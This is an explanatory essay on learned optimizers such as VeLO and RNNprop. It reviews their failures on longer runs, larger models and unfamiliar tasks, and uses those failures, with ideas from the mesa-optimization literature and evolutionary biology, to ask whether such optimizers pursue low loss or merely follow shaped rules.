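# What the failures of learned optimizers show about whether they pursue low loss

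## What a learned optimizer is, and what pursuing low loss would mean

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that trains other neural networks. It replaces the hand-written rules that most training uses today, such as gradient descent and Adam. Researchers train the optimizer itself on many practice problems, adjusting it until the networks it trains perform well. The idea dates from the early 1990s. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) revived it for deep learning, with optimizers that beat the standard hand-designed ones on the kinds of problem they were made for.

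Learned optimizers are still rare in practice, partly because they often fail on problems unlike the ones in their training. Their makers selected them for producing low error, and these failures bear on whether the optimizers therefore pursue low error.

### Loss, gradient and update step

A neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of training data, and the aim of training is to find weights that make it small. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Moving each weight a short way against its gradient therefore tends to lower the loss, and one such move is an update step. Gradient descent is this move, repeated:

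φ(t+1) = φ(t) − αg

Here φ(t) stands for the weights after t steps, g for the gradient at that point, and α for the learning rate, a small number that someone has to choose. In a toy network with one weight and a loss of φ², the loss at φ = 3 is 9 and the gradient is 6. With α = 0.1, the weight moves to 2.4 and the loss drops to 5.76. With α = 1.1, the weight overshoots to −3.6, the loss rises to 12.96, and every further step increases it. A run diverges when the loss or the weights grow like this instead of settling, which can happen even with a hand-designed rule.

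A learned optimizer keeps the outline of the formula and puts a network where αg was:

φ(t+1) = φ(t) − U(g, ...; θ)

U is the update rule and θ is its own set of weights, separate from φ, the weights of the network being trained. The dots stand for any other inputs the designers supply, such as the current weights, the loss, or running averages of earlier gradients. U can be very small. *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) describes one with 197 weights that takes in 39 numbers for each parameter it updates. The same small network handles every parameter, so it can be applied to models of any size.

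### Inner training and meta-training

In inner training, the optimizer trains another network for a number of steps called the horizon. Meta-training is the outer process that adjusts θ. Each iteration draws a task (a network to train, some data and a loss), runs inner training with the current θ, scores the result using the meta-objective, and changes θ in a direction that would have improved the score.

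Researchers mostly use one of two meta-objectives. If ℓ(t) is the loss at step t and N is the horizon, they are

average loss over the run: (1/N) Σ ℓ(t)

loss at the last step: ℓ(N)

Andrychowicz and colleagues used a weighted sum of the losses along the run to cover both final loss and average loss. Putting all the weight on the last step gives the final loss, and weighting the steps equally gives the average, up to a constant factor. They chose equal weights because a score that depends only on the last step gave their meta-training method very little information.

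Somebody who tries seven learning rates for Adam and keeps the one with the lowest loss has selected a setting by its results. Metz and colleagues see "no formal difference" between that and training a learned optimizer. But a learned optimizer has far more settings, too many to search by trying values at random.

### VeLO

VeLO, short for Versatile Learned Optimizer, came out of Google Research in 2022 and is still a baseline for newer work. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes a design with two levels. The weights of a neural network are grouped into blocks called tensors, typically one or two per layer. For each tensor, VeLO runs a copy of an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The LSTM sets a scale for the step size and generates the weights of a second, very small network, with four units in each hidden layer, by blending sets of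 weights learned in meta-training. The small network then runs once for each parameter in the tensor and outputs that parameter's update. This split keeps the computation manageable, because a large model has vastly more parameters than tensors, and running a 512-unit LSTM is practical for each tensor but not for each parameter.

The small network works mainly from running statistics of its parameter's gradient. The LSTM receives summaries of the whole tensor (the mean and variance of its weights, and averages of its gradients and squared gradients). It also receives two inputs that matter more for whether the optimizer pursues low loss: the fraction of training completed and the loss itself. VeLO can compute the fraction because the user states the planned number of steps at the start. For the loss, VeLO keeps running averages over shorter and longer stretches, compares them in pairs, and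 turns each comparison into a number that is close to −1 when the loss is falling, 0 when it is flat, and 1 when it is diverging. The optimizer therefore receives information about whether inner training is going well, but this does not establish that θ makes good use of it.

Metz and colleagues meta-trained the optimizer with evolution strategies, a way of improving a system by random variation. A worker machine draws a task and makes two altered copies of θ by adding and subtracting the same small random perturbation. It trains the task's network to completion with each copy, from the same starting weights and on the same data, and compares only the final losses, regardless of how each run reached them. A central machine pools tens of thousands of these comparisons and shifts θ towards the perturbations that gave lower losses.

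The practice tasks were small: image classifiers, autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input), language models, and other learned optimizers. Runs lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps for most of meta-training and up to 200,000 in its last phase. The longest run length, 200,000 steps, is the meta-training horizon. Meta-training used 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

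Saying that this process selected θ for low loss simplifies slightly. VeLO's meta-objective is the loss at the end of a run. Metz and colleagues warn that the loss can level off or even rise partway through, which isn't a failure by the standard that shaped the optimizer. Losses on different tasks also have different scales, so the team rescaled every task's contribution to the same length, which meant "losing a well-defined meta-objective". The team also intervened by hand, returning to an earlier version of θ when the optimizer diverged on evaluation tasks and lengthening the practice runs when it did poorly on long runs. It is still fair to say that the process favoured low final loss on each task.

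When meta-training ends, θ is frozen. During a later inner training run, VeLO's memory still changes, since the LSTM state and the running averages update at every step, but the mapping from inputs and memory to updates stays fixed, even if the run goes badly. Andrychowicz and colleagues also froze their optimizer's weights before evaluating it.

That leaves θ exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the meta-training tasks and the task the optimizer is now used on. The difference can be very large. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), the meta-training tasks are four networks with under 10,000 parameters each, trained for 160 steps. The finished optimizer then trains the language models BERT and GPT, a Vision Transformer and a graph network without further adjustment, though none of these architectures appeared in its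 meta-training. Newer designs, including those in *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) and *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), handle distribution shift better than VeLO did.

### Selected for low loss, or pursuing it

Meta-training selected θ for low loss, but this leaves open whether the finished rule pursues low loss or was merely shaped by that selection. A similar question arises for animals, which evolution selected for fitness. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) describes evolution as having done this "very mechanically" for a long time. Answering the question for learned optimizers requires three definitions.

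A *shaped rule* is a fixed mapping from inputs to updates that exists because it lowered loss in the past, and that stays the same whether or not it lowers loss now. A farming family that sows its beans on the first of May every year follows a rule of this kind. The date became the custom because families who sowed in April kept losing seedlings to frost. The family doesn't check the forecast, so it sows on the first even in a year when frost threatens in mid-May.

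*Goal pursuit* is behaviour guided by the outcome it tends towards, so that it would change if that outcome became less likely. For example, a driver going to the hospital who finds the road closed tries another one.

*Limited competence* is a lack of the information, range of actions or skill needed to reach a goal that the system does have. The same driver, in a strange town at night without a map, may end up ten miles from the hospital even though she was trying to get there the whole way.

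A learned optimizer could pursue low loss even with frozen weights. A thermostat's wiring never changes, yet it turns the heating on when the room cools. Similarly, a frozen θ that takes the loss as an input could give different, better-suited updates once the loss stops falling, or it could continue as before. The definition of goal pursuit requires only that behaviour depend in the right way on how the outcome is going, so a thermostat can meet it without awareness or desires.

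Others define optimization and objectives by what happens inside a system. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and explained that he and his co-authors had chosen to call a system an optimizer if it internally runs some sort of search according to an objective. A learned optimizer is named for the job it does, so it might not be an optimizer under this definition. VeLO's published design turns each set of inputs into one update per parameter and has no separate stage that compares candidate updates, though the LSTM's weights could conceivably implement something of the kind. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the paper Hubinger was discussing, also distinguishes the objective a system actively uses from the objective that an observer with perfect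 powers of inference would infer from its behaviour. Because failures are behaviour, they can be direct evidence about whether an optimizer responds to its outcomes, but only indirect evidence about whether it contains a search.

### When a failure is evidence

Good results on the practice tasks cannot tell a shaped rule from a goal-pursuer. An algorithm selected by some objective will score well on that objective to the degree that the selection worked, as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* points out, and that holds for either kind. Outside the meta-training conditions selection no longer vouches for the result, so a difference between them has room to show. Whether a given failure does reveal one depends on the likelihood ratio:

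P(failure | shaped rule) / P(failure | goal-pursuer of limited competence)

A likelihood ratio of 3 triples the prior odds that the optimizer is a shaped rule rather than a goal-pursuer. A failure that both hypotheses predict equally well has a ratio of 1 and should leave those odds unchanged.

The words "of limited competence" matter in the lower half because a goal-pursuer of unlimited skill would hardly ever fail. Compared with one, any failure would look like strong evidence of a shaped rule. The fair comparison is with a goal-pursuer that has VeLO's inputs, VeLO's range of possible updates and whatever skill 4,000 TPU-months of training could give it.

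How specifically we describe the failure also matters. "The loss diverged" may be about as probable on either hypothesis. A much more specific observation is that the loss diverged, the loss inputs stayed near 1 for thousands of steps, and the updates were the same as they would have been with those inputs at −1. That observation could be much more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. We can't look up either probability, so people have to argue for them from how the optimizer works and what it does, and they disagree.

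One view is that the failures show the optimizer to be a rule shaped by training, which keeps producing the updates that used to work after they have stopped working. Another is that the optimizer pursues low loss, but with so little information, range and skill that any goal-pursuer with the same limits would fail in the same places. A third is that the failures don't favor either account, because both predict them about equally well.

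## What goes wrong outside the training conditions

### A different activation function

In 2016, a routine design change was enough to make a learned optimizer fail. The change was a swap between two activation functions, the simple formulas that units in a neural network apply to their output before passing it on. One was the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers as they are.

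Andrychowicz and colleagues had meta-trained this optimizer only on 100-step runs of training a small network, with one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units, to recognize handwritten digits. It still worked when the network had a second hidden layer or twice as many units, and when the run lasted 200 steps.

*Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) describes how Lv, Jiang and Li rebuilt the optimizer and tested it further from its training conditions. They also meta-trained their own design, RNNprop, on the same small network. The table shows the final loss on that network with four activation functions, from 100 runs of each. ELU is a smoothed variant of ReLU, and tanh resembles the sigmoid but ranges from −1 to 1.

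| Activation function | Rebuilt 2016 optimizer | RNNprop | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid (as in meta-training) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| tanh | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| ReLU | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| ELU | 13.51 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The rebuilt optimizer has the lowest loss in the sigmoid row and the highest in every other row, but the failures differ a lot in severity. A network that gave all ten digits equal probability would have a loss of ln 10, about 2.30. With ReLU and tanh, the optimizer's final loss was well below that, so it did train the network, though much less well than Adam did. With ELU, its final loss was far above 2.30.

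Lv and colleagues also used the rebuilt optimizer to train a small LSTM to continue a noisy sine wave. The mean squared error was 26.43, against 0.62 for Adam. The waves had heights drawn evenly between 0 and 10, so a network that always output zero would have had an error of about 16.7. On a two-layer LSTM the error was 5.06, which is lower than the error from always outputting zero but more than ten times Adam's 0.44.

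The same optimizer failed on all three convolutional networks (a standard type for images) that the team tried. Andrychowicz and colleagues had shown that their design could train convolutional networks faster than hand-designed optimizers if it practised on convolutional networks first. The design could therefore train such networks, but not with the θ it learned from practice on the small sigmoid network.

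*Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) reports the same weakness in a separate test of the 2016 design. The test kept the digit images and changed only the network, first to one with ReLU units and then to a two-layer convolutional network, also with ReLU units. The optimizer did badly on both.

Researchers overcame this kind of failure within about a year. RNNprop was meta-trained only on the sigmoid network, yet it slightly outperformed Adam on all four activation functions. Wichrowska and colleagues meta-trained their optimizer on textbook test functions in two dimensions, quadratic bowls, logistic regression and other toy problems, some with added noise or distorted scales. None of these problems involved a neural network. Moving from them to neural networks is a much larger shift than changing the activation function, but the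 optimizer still trained small fully connected and convolutional networks about as well as Adam did.

### Longer runs

Run length remained a problem for longer. Lv and colleagues ran the rebuilt optimizer for 10,000 steps on the network it was trained on, changing only the length of the run. It stopped lowering the loss after about 400 steps, four times the length of its training runs, and then the loss rose steeply.

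RNNprop was also trained on runs of only 100 steps, but it kept lowering the loss for all 10,000. Its progress slowed, and the hand-designed optimizers eventually overtook it, though Adam ended with a lower loss only if its learning rate was in the narrow range between 0.004 and 0.01.

Wichrowska and colleagues tested their optimizer by training Inception V3 and ResNet V2, two large image classifiers, on ImageNet photographs. For the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, the optimizer performed about as well as hand-designed optimizers tuned for those models. Later the loss rose and leveled off, at about 6.5 for Inception V3. Assigning equal probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories would give a loss of about 6.9, so if the 6.5 is an ordinary classification loss, Inception V3 had lost most of what it had learned.

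The practice runs were also long, so run length alone may not explain this. Their lengths varied widely around an average of roughly 12,750 steps, going by the distributions that Wichrowska and colleagues give. Many lasted 10,000 steps or more, but all were on toy problems. Inception V3 changed the size and type of the problem as well as the run length, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes.

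VeLO, the large 2022 optimizer, offers a cleaner comparison because Metz and colleagues tested it before and after lengthening its meta-training runs. When those runs lasted at most 20,000 steps, VeLO did well on some tasks with training runs of up to 100,000 steps, but on others the loss rose and fell in a way that suggested instability. Further meta-training on runs of up to 200,000 steps removed the instability on an image classifier and greatly improved the results on two small Transformers.

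The finished VeLO still got worse relative to other optimizers as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps. The most dramatic case was in training a graph network, a model that works on points and the links between them. The points were atoms, the links were the distances between them, and the network learned to predict the energies of known crystals. VeLO did better in 46,000 steps than the baseline did in 184,000, and it remained far ahead up to about 150,000 steps. From 200,000 steps, its results worsened both relative to the baseline and in absolute terms.

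The result shows that planning a longer run gave a worse model, not that a healthy run broke down at step 200,000. VeLO's updates depend on the fraction of training completed, so a run planned for 200,000 steps differs from one planned for 150,000 well before either ends.

The decline also began inside the range that meta-training covered. Metz and colleagues drew run lengths log-uniformly between 200 and 200,000 steps, so a run was as likely to last under 2,000 steps as over 20,000. Only about 4% of runs drawn this way are longer than 150,000 steps. The nominal horizon of 200,000 steps therefore overstates how much training VeLO had near the top of the range.

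### Larger models

Metz and colleagues found that VeLO fell behind, or got worse, on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Few of its training tasks had used models even 5% of that size.

One test used Vision Transformers, which apply the Transformer design to images. VeLO matched or beat Adam on all the models in the smaller "B" class, started to fall behind on a model of about 300 million parameters, and was clearly behind on one of about 650 million. Adam was a strong baseline because researchers had spent more than a year tuning its learning rate schedule, weight decay and other settings by hand. VeLO still trained the large models in a single attempt with no tuning.

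VeLO did much worse on a language model of 8 billion parameters. Training was unstable, and the loss was higher than with Adafactor, a hand-designed relative of Adam, at the same step, even though VeLO used four times as much data per update and nobody had tuned Adafactor for the comparison. This was one run, and the software made VeLO treat each layer separately, without the signals that its per-tensor LSTMs normally exchange. That restriction can't be the whole explanation, since VeLO was under it too when it matched Adafactor with a tuned learning rate on a 300-million-parameter language model.

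The effect of model size also depended on the kind of model. Metz and colleagues trained three families of network at many widths for 10,000 steps each, and compared VeLO with Adam, using Adam's best learning rate for each width. On Transformers, VeLO's advantage stayed roughly constant as the models grew. A Transformer with 10 million parameters did better with VeLO than one with 100 million did with Adam. On autoencoders and image classifiers, the advantage shrank as the models grew, and Adam matched or beat VeLO at larger sizes.

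The clearest case of divergence was a language model with only 100 million parameters. Metz and colleagues trained it on 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) at several batch sizes, and many of the runs diverged. They traced the problem to the activations, the numbers that the network's layers pass to one another. VeLO's updates made the weights extremely large, and the activations grew with them until they were too big for the computer to handle precisely.

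Adding a very small amount of weight decay, a standard way of discouraging large weights, made training stable. The team added a penalty to the loss that grew with the squared size of the weights, with a strength of 10⁻⁶. VeLO itself stayed the same, but the gradients it received now included a slight pull towards smaller weights. With this change, VeLO did better than Adafactor with a tuned learning rate at small batch sizes, but worse at very large ones. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same amount of weight decay did not prevent instability.

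### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions rather than from correct answers. VeLO's meta-training included no reinforcement learning tasks. Metz and colleagues tested it on the Ant task from Brax, a physics simulator, to see how far it could generalize beyond its meta-training. The task is to control a simulated four-legged body with eight joints, and the reward is roughly the distance the body travels to the right.

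Metz and colleagues ran the test with two ways of producing the gradients. The first was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which trained both the network that controls the ant and a larger one that predicts future reward. With PPO, the ant learned to walk under VeLO, but its reward was considerably lower than with Adam at its default settings. The second was evolution strategies, which had also been used to meta-train VeLO and here trained only the controlling network. The ant does not move at the start of training, and under VeLO it never got beyond standing in place, while under Adam it learned to walk. The researchers tried several planned run lengths, so a single badly chosen number of steps does not explain the result.

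Unfamiliarity may not explain all of this, because evolution strategies supplied the gradients in 8% of VeLO's meta-training tasks. On a wider benchmark of 109 tasks, VeLO still did poorly on some that used evolution strategies and on some that involved training another learned optimizer, although its meta-training had included both kinds of task.

The tasks used in reinforcement learning do not seem to be the obstacle either. VeLO trained a Decision Transformer with 200 million parameters to play 46 Atari games, and did about as well as a tuned Adam with its own learning rate schedule. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded games by predicting what comes next in a sequence of images, actions and scores, so training it is the same sort of prediction problem as language modelling, with an ordinary loss and a fixed dataset.

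### Unfamiliar models that VeLO trained well

Metz and colleagues also tested VeLO on many models of types not used in its meta-training, and it did well in most of these tests. For comparison, VeLO outperformed NAdamW, a flexible variant of Adam, on more than 85% of 83 small tasks similar to its meta-training tasks. NAdamW used the best of 1,000 settings tried for each task.

VeLO performed about as well on two NeRF models, which learn a three-dimensional scene from photographs, as NAdamW did after its 1,000 trials, even though no NeRF model appeared in meta-training. VeLO's results were similar or slightly better on MLP-Mixer, an image classifier with an unfamiliar layout. On Faster R-CNN, a model that finds objects in pictures, VeLO reached a lower training loss than the usual hand-designed method. It also beat a published baseline at distillation, in which a smaller network learns to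 copy a larger one. The longest distillation runs used larger batches to keep the number of steps within VeLO's range.

Metz and colleagues ran six further tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes machine learning benchmarks. All six models were much larger than those in meta-training. One was a translation model and two were speech recognition models, though meta-training had included neither task. On each test, they compared VeLO with 20 trials of Adam at different learning rates and weight decays. VeLO matched or beat the best Adam trial on five of the six.

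The exception was a graph network that predicts properties of molecules. On this task, roughly half of the settings tried for Adam did better than VeLO. Metz and colleagues suggest that the task was too different from anything in meta-training, which contained neither graph networks nor scientific data.

That explanation must be incomplete. The crystal-energy model described above is also a graph network trained on scientific data, and VeLO did better than Adam on it with a quarter of the steps. That comparison was easier for VeLO because Adam used a constant learning rate chosen from five values, whereas the molecule test allowed Adam a schedule. But VeLO still trained an unfamiliar graph network well, so a model type's absence from meta-training is a poor guide to whether VeLO will fail on it. Very long runs and very large models are better warning signs, though neither is fully reliable.

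### An independent test

Metz and colleagues designed VeLO and also ran the tests described so far. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested it independently on four MLCommons workloads. They chose workloads that they considered close to VeLO's meta-training, and compared it with five hand-designed optimizers. Each of these had one default configuration, with no tuning for the individual workload. The training losses after a fixed number of steps were:

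| Workload | Steps | Best hand-designed optimizer | VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts (Criteo) | 7,000 | 0.1220 (NAdamW) | 0.1229 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans (FastMRI) | 36,000 | 0.2692 (NAdam) | 0.2804 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 150,000 | 0.0470 (Adam and NAdamW) | 0.1046 |
| Predicting molecular properties (OGBG) | 80,000 | 0.0165 (Adam) | 0.0153 |

On training loss, VeLO won on one workload out of four. Its largest shortfall was on ImageNet, which also had the longest run, close to the lengths at which Metz and colleagues saw VeLO's advantage fade. The ranking was different on validation loss, which measures error on data kept out of training. There, VeLO was the best of the six optimizers on ImageNet and the worst on OGBG. Meta-training selected VeLO for low training loss, so the training results are more direct evidence of whether it pursues that.

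The OGBG row looks inconsistent with the earlier result, because this is the molecule task on which VeLO had only reached the 50th percentile of Adam's trials. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of baselines. Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with 20 settings of Adam, drawn from a range that the benchmark's organizers had picked because it worked well. Rezk and colleagues compared it with a single default setting of each optimizer. Two of their five optimizers had no learning rate schedule and finished with about twice VeLO's loss. An optimizer can beat these baselines and still lose to half of a well-chosen set of Adam settings.

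VeLO's lead in the independent test was also small. When Rezk and colleagues limited the training time instead of the number of steps, VeLO ended with a loss of 0.0164 and Adam with 0.0165. The two teams used different versions of the benchmark, so their losses are not directly comparable. VeLO may therefore not have trained the graph network any better in 2023 than in 2022.

The choice of baseline matters on ImageNet too, but in the other direction. Rezk and colleagues also list a baseline tuned by hyperparameter search. Its final training loss was 0.55, about five times VeLO's, but its validation loss was much lower than VeLO's. Such tuning aims at good results on new data and can leave the training loss high. A tuned baseline is therefore not always harder to beat on training loss, which is what VeLO was selected for.

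Rezk and colleagues' other main finding is that VeLO's results can depend on the planned number of steps the user enters, although Metz and colleagues had presented it as an optimizer with no settings to tune. Rezk and colleagues entered either the full number of steps that would fit into the time limit or three quarters of it, and measured how long VeLO took to reach a target loss taken from the best-performing optimizer on each workload. VeLO reached the training target on OGBG only with the full number, and on Criteo only with the smaller one. On ImageNet and FastMRI it missed the training target with both.

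The Criteo reversal is weak evidence, because the two versions finished with almost the same loss, 0.1232 with the full number of planned steps and 0.1236 with the smaller number. On all four workloads, the smaller number led to a higher final training loss, and on ImageNet the loss was 0.145 instead of 0.086. So the planned number of steps affects the outcome, sometimes a great deal, and a user who does not know how long training will last has to guess that number.

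### Divergence, stagnation and losing to a rival

Metz and colleagues count VeLO as failing whenever it does not perform comparably to a tuned baseline, a standard they call "a high bar". Under that definition, a run that breaks down numerically and a run that ends slightly behind the result of a year of hand-tuning are both failures. Judging whether an optimizer pursues low loss requires separating the two.

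Apart from diverging, a run can stagnate, meaning the loss stops falling while still far above what another optimizer reaches on the same task. In the remaining cases, the loss falls to a reasonable level, but another optimizer reaches a lower loss or gets there sooner. Only divergence and stagnation are failures to lower the loss. Being outperformed depends as much on the other optimizer as on the learned one, and hand-designed optimizers often outperform one another. In the independent test, Adam had the lowest training loss on only one workload, where it tied with NAdamW, and the two optimizers based on plain momentum had the lowest loss on none.

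| Test | Outcome | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design, 10,000 steps (Lv and colleagues) | Loss rises after about 400 steps | Divergence |
| 2016 design, ELU units (Lv and colleagues) | Loss of 13.51, against 0.26 for Adam | Divergence |
| 2016 design, tanh units (Lv and colleagues) | Loss of 0.50, against 0.31 for Adam | Behind a rival |
| Inception V3 (Wichrowska and colleagues) | Loss rises again, then stays near 6.5 | Stagnation |
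| VeLO, 100M language model (Metz and colleagues) | Weights and activations grow without limit | Divergence |
| VeLO, 650M Vision Transformer (Metz and colleagues) | Trains, but less well than Adam | Behind a rival |
| VeLO, Ant with PPO (Metz and colleagues) | Walks, with less reward than under Adam | Behind a rival |
| VeLO, Ant with evolution strategies (Metz and colleagues) | Never gets beyond standing still | Stagnation |
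| VeLO, Criteo, FastMRI and ImageNet (Rezk and colleagues) | Higher training loss than the best rival | Behind a rival |

Some cases are hard to classify. The ELU result is only a final loss, and I have called it divergence because the network ended so much worse than an even guess. The Ant results are measured in reward, which is related to the optimizer's loss but not the same as it. VeLO's run on the 8-billion-parameter model was both unstable and behind its rival. On the crystal-energy network, the loss fell in the longest runs, but the extra steps made the result worse than a shorter run would have given.

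VeLO's meta-objective counts only the loss at the end of a run, so a loss that rises partway through is not always a sign of failure either. The divergence on the 100-million-parameter language model can't be explained this way, because those runs never recovered. That result is from 2022, however, and the problem has a known fix.

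## The view that the failures reveal a shaped rule

The diverging runs make the best case for a shaped rule. An optimizer that finishes slightly behind Adam may only be less good at lowering the loss. That is harder to say of the rebuilt 2016 optimizer, which sent the loss steeply upwards on its long run. The argument from runs like this one has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that pursues an outcome changes its means when they stop producing that outcome.
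2. Under distribution shift, a learned optimizer goes on turning gradients into steps in the same way while the loss rises.
3. Therefore the loss was not guiding its updates, and the optimizer is a shaped rule.

The first premise is close to a common definition of an agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe agents as systems that choose actions to bring about some outcome, and that would act differently "if they knew" the consequences of their actions had changed. Their example is a firm that adjusts its prices when supply or demand shifts. A firm that hasn't heard about a fall in demand keeps its old prices even though it still wants a profit, so the premise only applies to a system that gets information about the outcome and has some other means available.

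The second premise is ambiguous. It may just mean that θ stays frozen, which doesn't rule out goal pursuit. To support the conclusion, it has to mean that the updates would have been the same if the loss had been falling. A loss curve can't show that, because the loss could also have risen while the optimizer was adjusting its updates badly.

For some optimizers, the design largely settles whether they pursue low loss. The 2016 optimizer receives gradients but not the loss, so a rising loss can affect its updates only by changing the gradients. Plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate follows the same formula even as it diverges, so by this argument it doesn't pursue low loss either. VeLO does receive the loss, and only experiments can show whether the loss guides its updates.

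### Organisms as executors of adaptations

Evolutionary biologists have had much the same argument about animals. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue against the idea that organisms strive to maximize their fitness, meaning roughly how well their genes spread. An organism gets its genes at conception, and selection shaped those genes under earlier conditions, with no information about the conditions this organism would meet. Present conditions therefore cannot explain why the organism is designed as it is. When its behaviour does promote fitness, it does so because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways its adaptations depend on.

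The same argument applies to a learned optimizer if the end of meta-training takes the place of conception. It also predicts the pattern of the early failures. The 2016 optimizer coped with a second hidden layer, which barely changed the problem it had been trained on, but did very badly with ELU units, which apparently changed the problem more.

Tooby and Cosmides also describe how people see that evolution favours fitness and wrongly conclude that organisms seek it. This mistake attributes a feature of the process to the mechanism it produced. Someone who argues that a learned optimizer must pursue low loss, since meta-training selected for it, makes the same mistake. The conclusion could still be true, but it needs other support.

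Human taste is a familiar example of an evolved response misfiring in a new environment. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, which takes its title from a phrase of Tooby and Cosmides, describes what would happen if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness. People who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. In fact they go on liking cheeseburgers. The preference helped when food was scarce, and it persists even as their health gets worse. According to the second premise, the optimizer's response also persists, and the result that once justified it no longer affects it.

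One limit of the comparison comes from Tooby and Cosmides themselves, who accept that some psychological structures contain goal-seeking parts. These parts use feedback to regulate behaviour until some internally represented state of the world comes about. A hungry person who finds one shop closed walks to another. That person is certainly pursuing food, though not fitness. By analogy, a learned optimizer that doesn't pursue its meta-objective might still pursue a more immediate goal, such as a lower loss over the next few steps.

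Animals also have no sense organ for fitness, so their taste in food cannot respond to how many descendants they will leave on a given diet. VeLO, however, receives the loss directly, so meta-training could have produced a response to it. The evolutionary argument is therefore stronger for optimizers that receive only gradients.

### The digger wasp

Philosophers' favourite example of a shaped rule is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the version that the engineer Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter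 made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced this anecdote to its source and found that the evidence had always been mixed. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported forty repetitions with one wasp, and the others he tried in her colony were just as persistent. These wasps seem to fit the argument, because they continued a routine that kept failing to produce its result. But in a second colony of the same species, the wasps took hold of the cricket after two or three trials and dragged it straight into the burrow. The wasps he tried in a third place the next day kept repeating the routine, like those in the first colony.

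The Peckhams later tried the test on an American *Sphex*, and she too gave up the inspection after a number of trials. Wooldridge left this out, although his probable source mentions it in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty trials. Keijzer adds that the wasps sometimes have practical reasons for inspecting again, so even the repetition isn't always a malfunction.

A diverging run is evidence about the optimizer that produced it, and much weaker evidence about learned optimizers in general. RNNprop had the same training as the rebuilt 2016 optimizer, yet it didn't diverge on the long run. Similarly, Fabre would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the species if he had stopped at the first colony.

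Behavior like the second colony's would count against the shaped-rule view. Those wasps started with the usual routine but dropped it after it had failed a few times. A learned optimizer with a memory could do the same within a single run, even with θ frozen. A loss that climbs for thousands of steps suggests that the 2016 optimizer either didn't change its routine or changed it in a way that didn't help.

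### Whether an update network searches

Hubinger's definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* is stricter. It requires a system to search internally according to an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because its designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle and the cap does no searching itself. Most image classifiers don't qualify either, because training optimized them for low error but they don't perform any optimization of their own.

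VeLO's update rule has no visible search stage, so by this standard it looks like a bottle cap, which is a product of optimization but does not optimize anything itself. The rule doesn't contain the objective either. The loss function is part of the task, and VeLO cannot calculate what the loss would be after a different update.

However, the same paper counts ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers, because they search through possible parameters and improve them according to an objective. Inner training as a whole fits that description, since it includes the loss function and the repeated steps as well as the update rule. Whether the system counts as an optimizer therefore depends on whether it is taken to be the update rule alone, which doesn't search even when training goes perfectly, or the whole loop, which searches even when a run diverges. Either way, the definition gives no reason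 to treat the failures as evidence.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* doesn't resolve this, because it sets aside systems like the 2016 optimizer, whose assigned task is optimization. Search may also be the wrong requirement. A commenter on an online version of one chapter, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, says that humans and the products of meta-learning both learn reasonably well without doing anything much like search, and doubts that even standard learning algorithms count as search.

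The paper is more useful on what kind of system to expect before seeing any failures. It compares two places where the work of optimization can happen: in training, which can tune a system's responses in advance, and in the finished system, which can work out a response to the case in front of it. Its toy model supposes that training has a total amount of optimization P to spend on N kinds of task, each needing a different policy. Making the system able to do an amount x of optimization for itself costs f(x), and training spreads the remainder over all N kinds. Each task then benefits from

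(P − f(x))/N + x

and training favours the x that makes this largest. If f(x) = x², for instance, the best x is N/2, as long as P is large enough to pay for it. Two kinds of task give x = 1 and twenty kinds give x = 10. Variety in the practice tasks favours a system that optimizes for itself, and a narrow set of tasks favours tuned responses.

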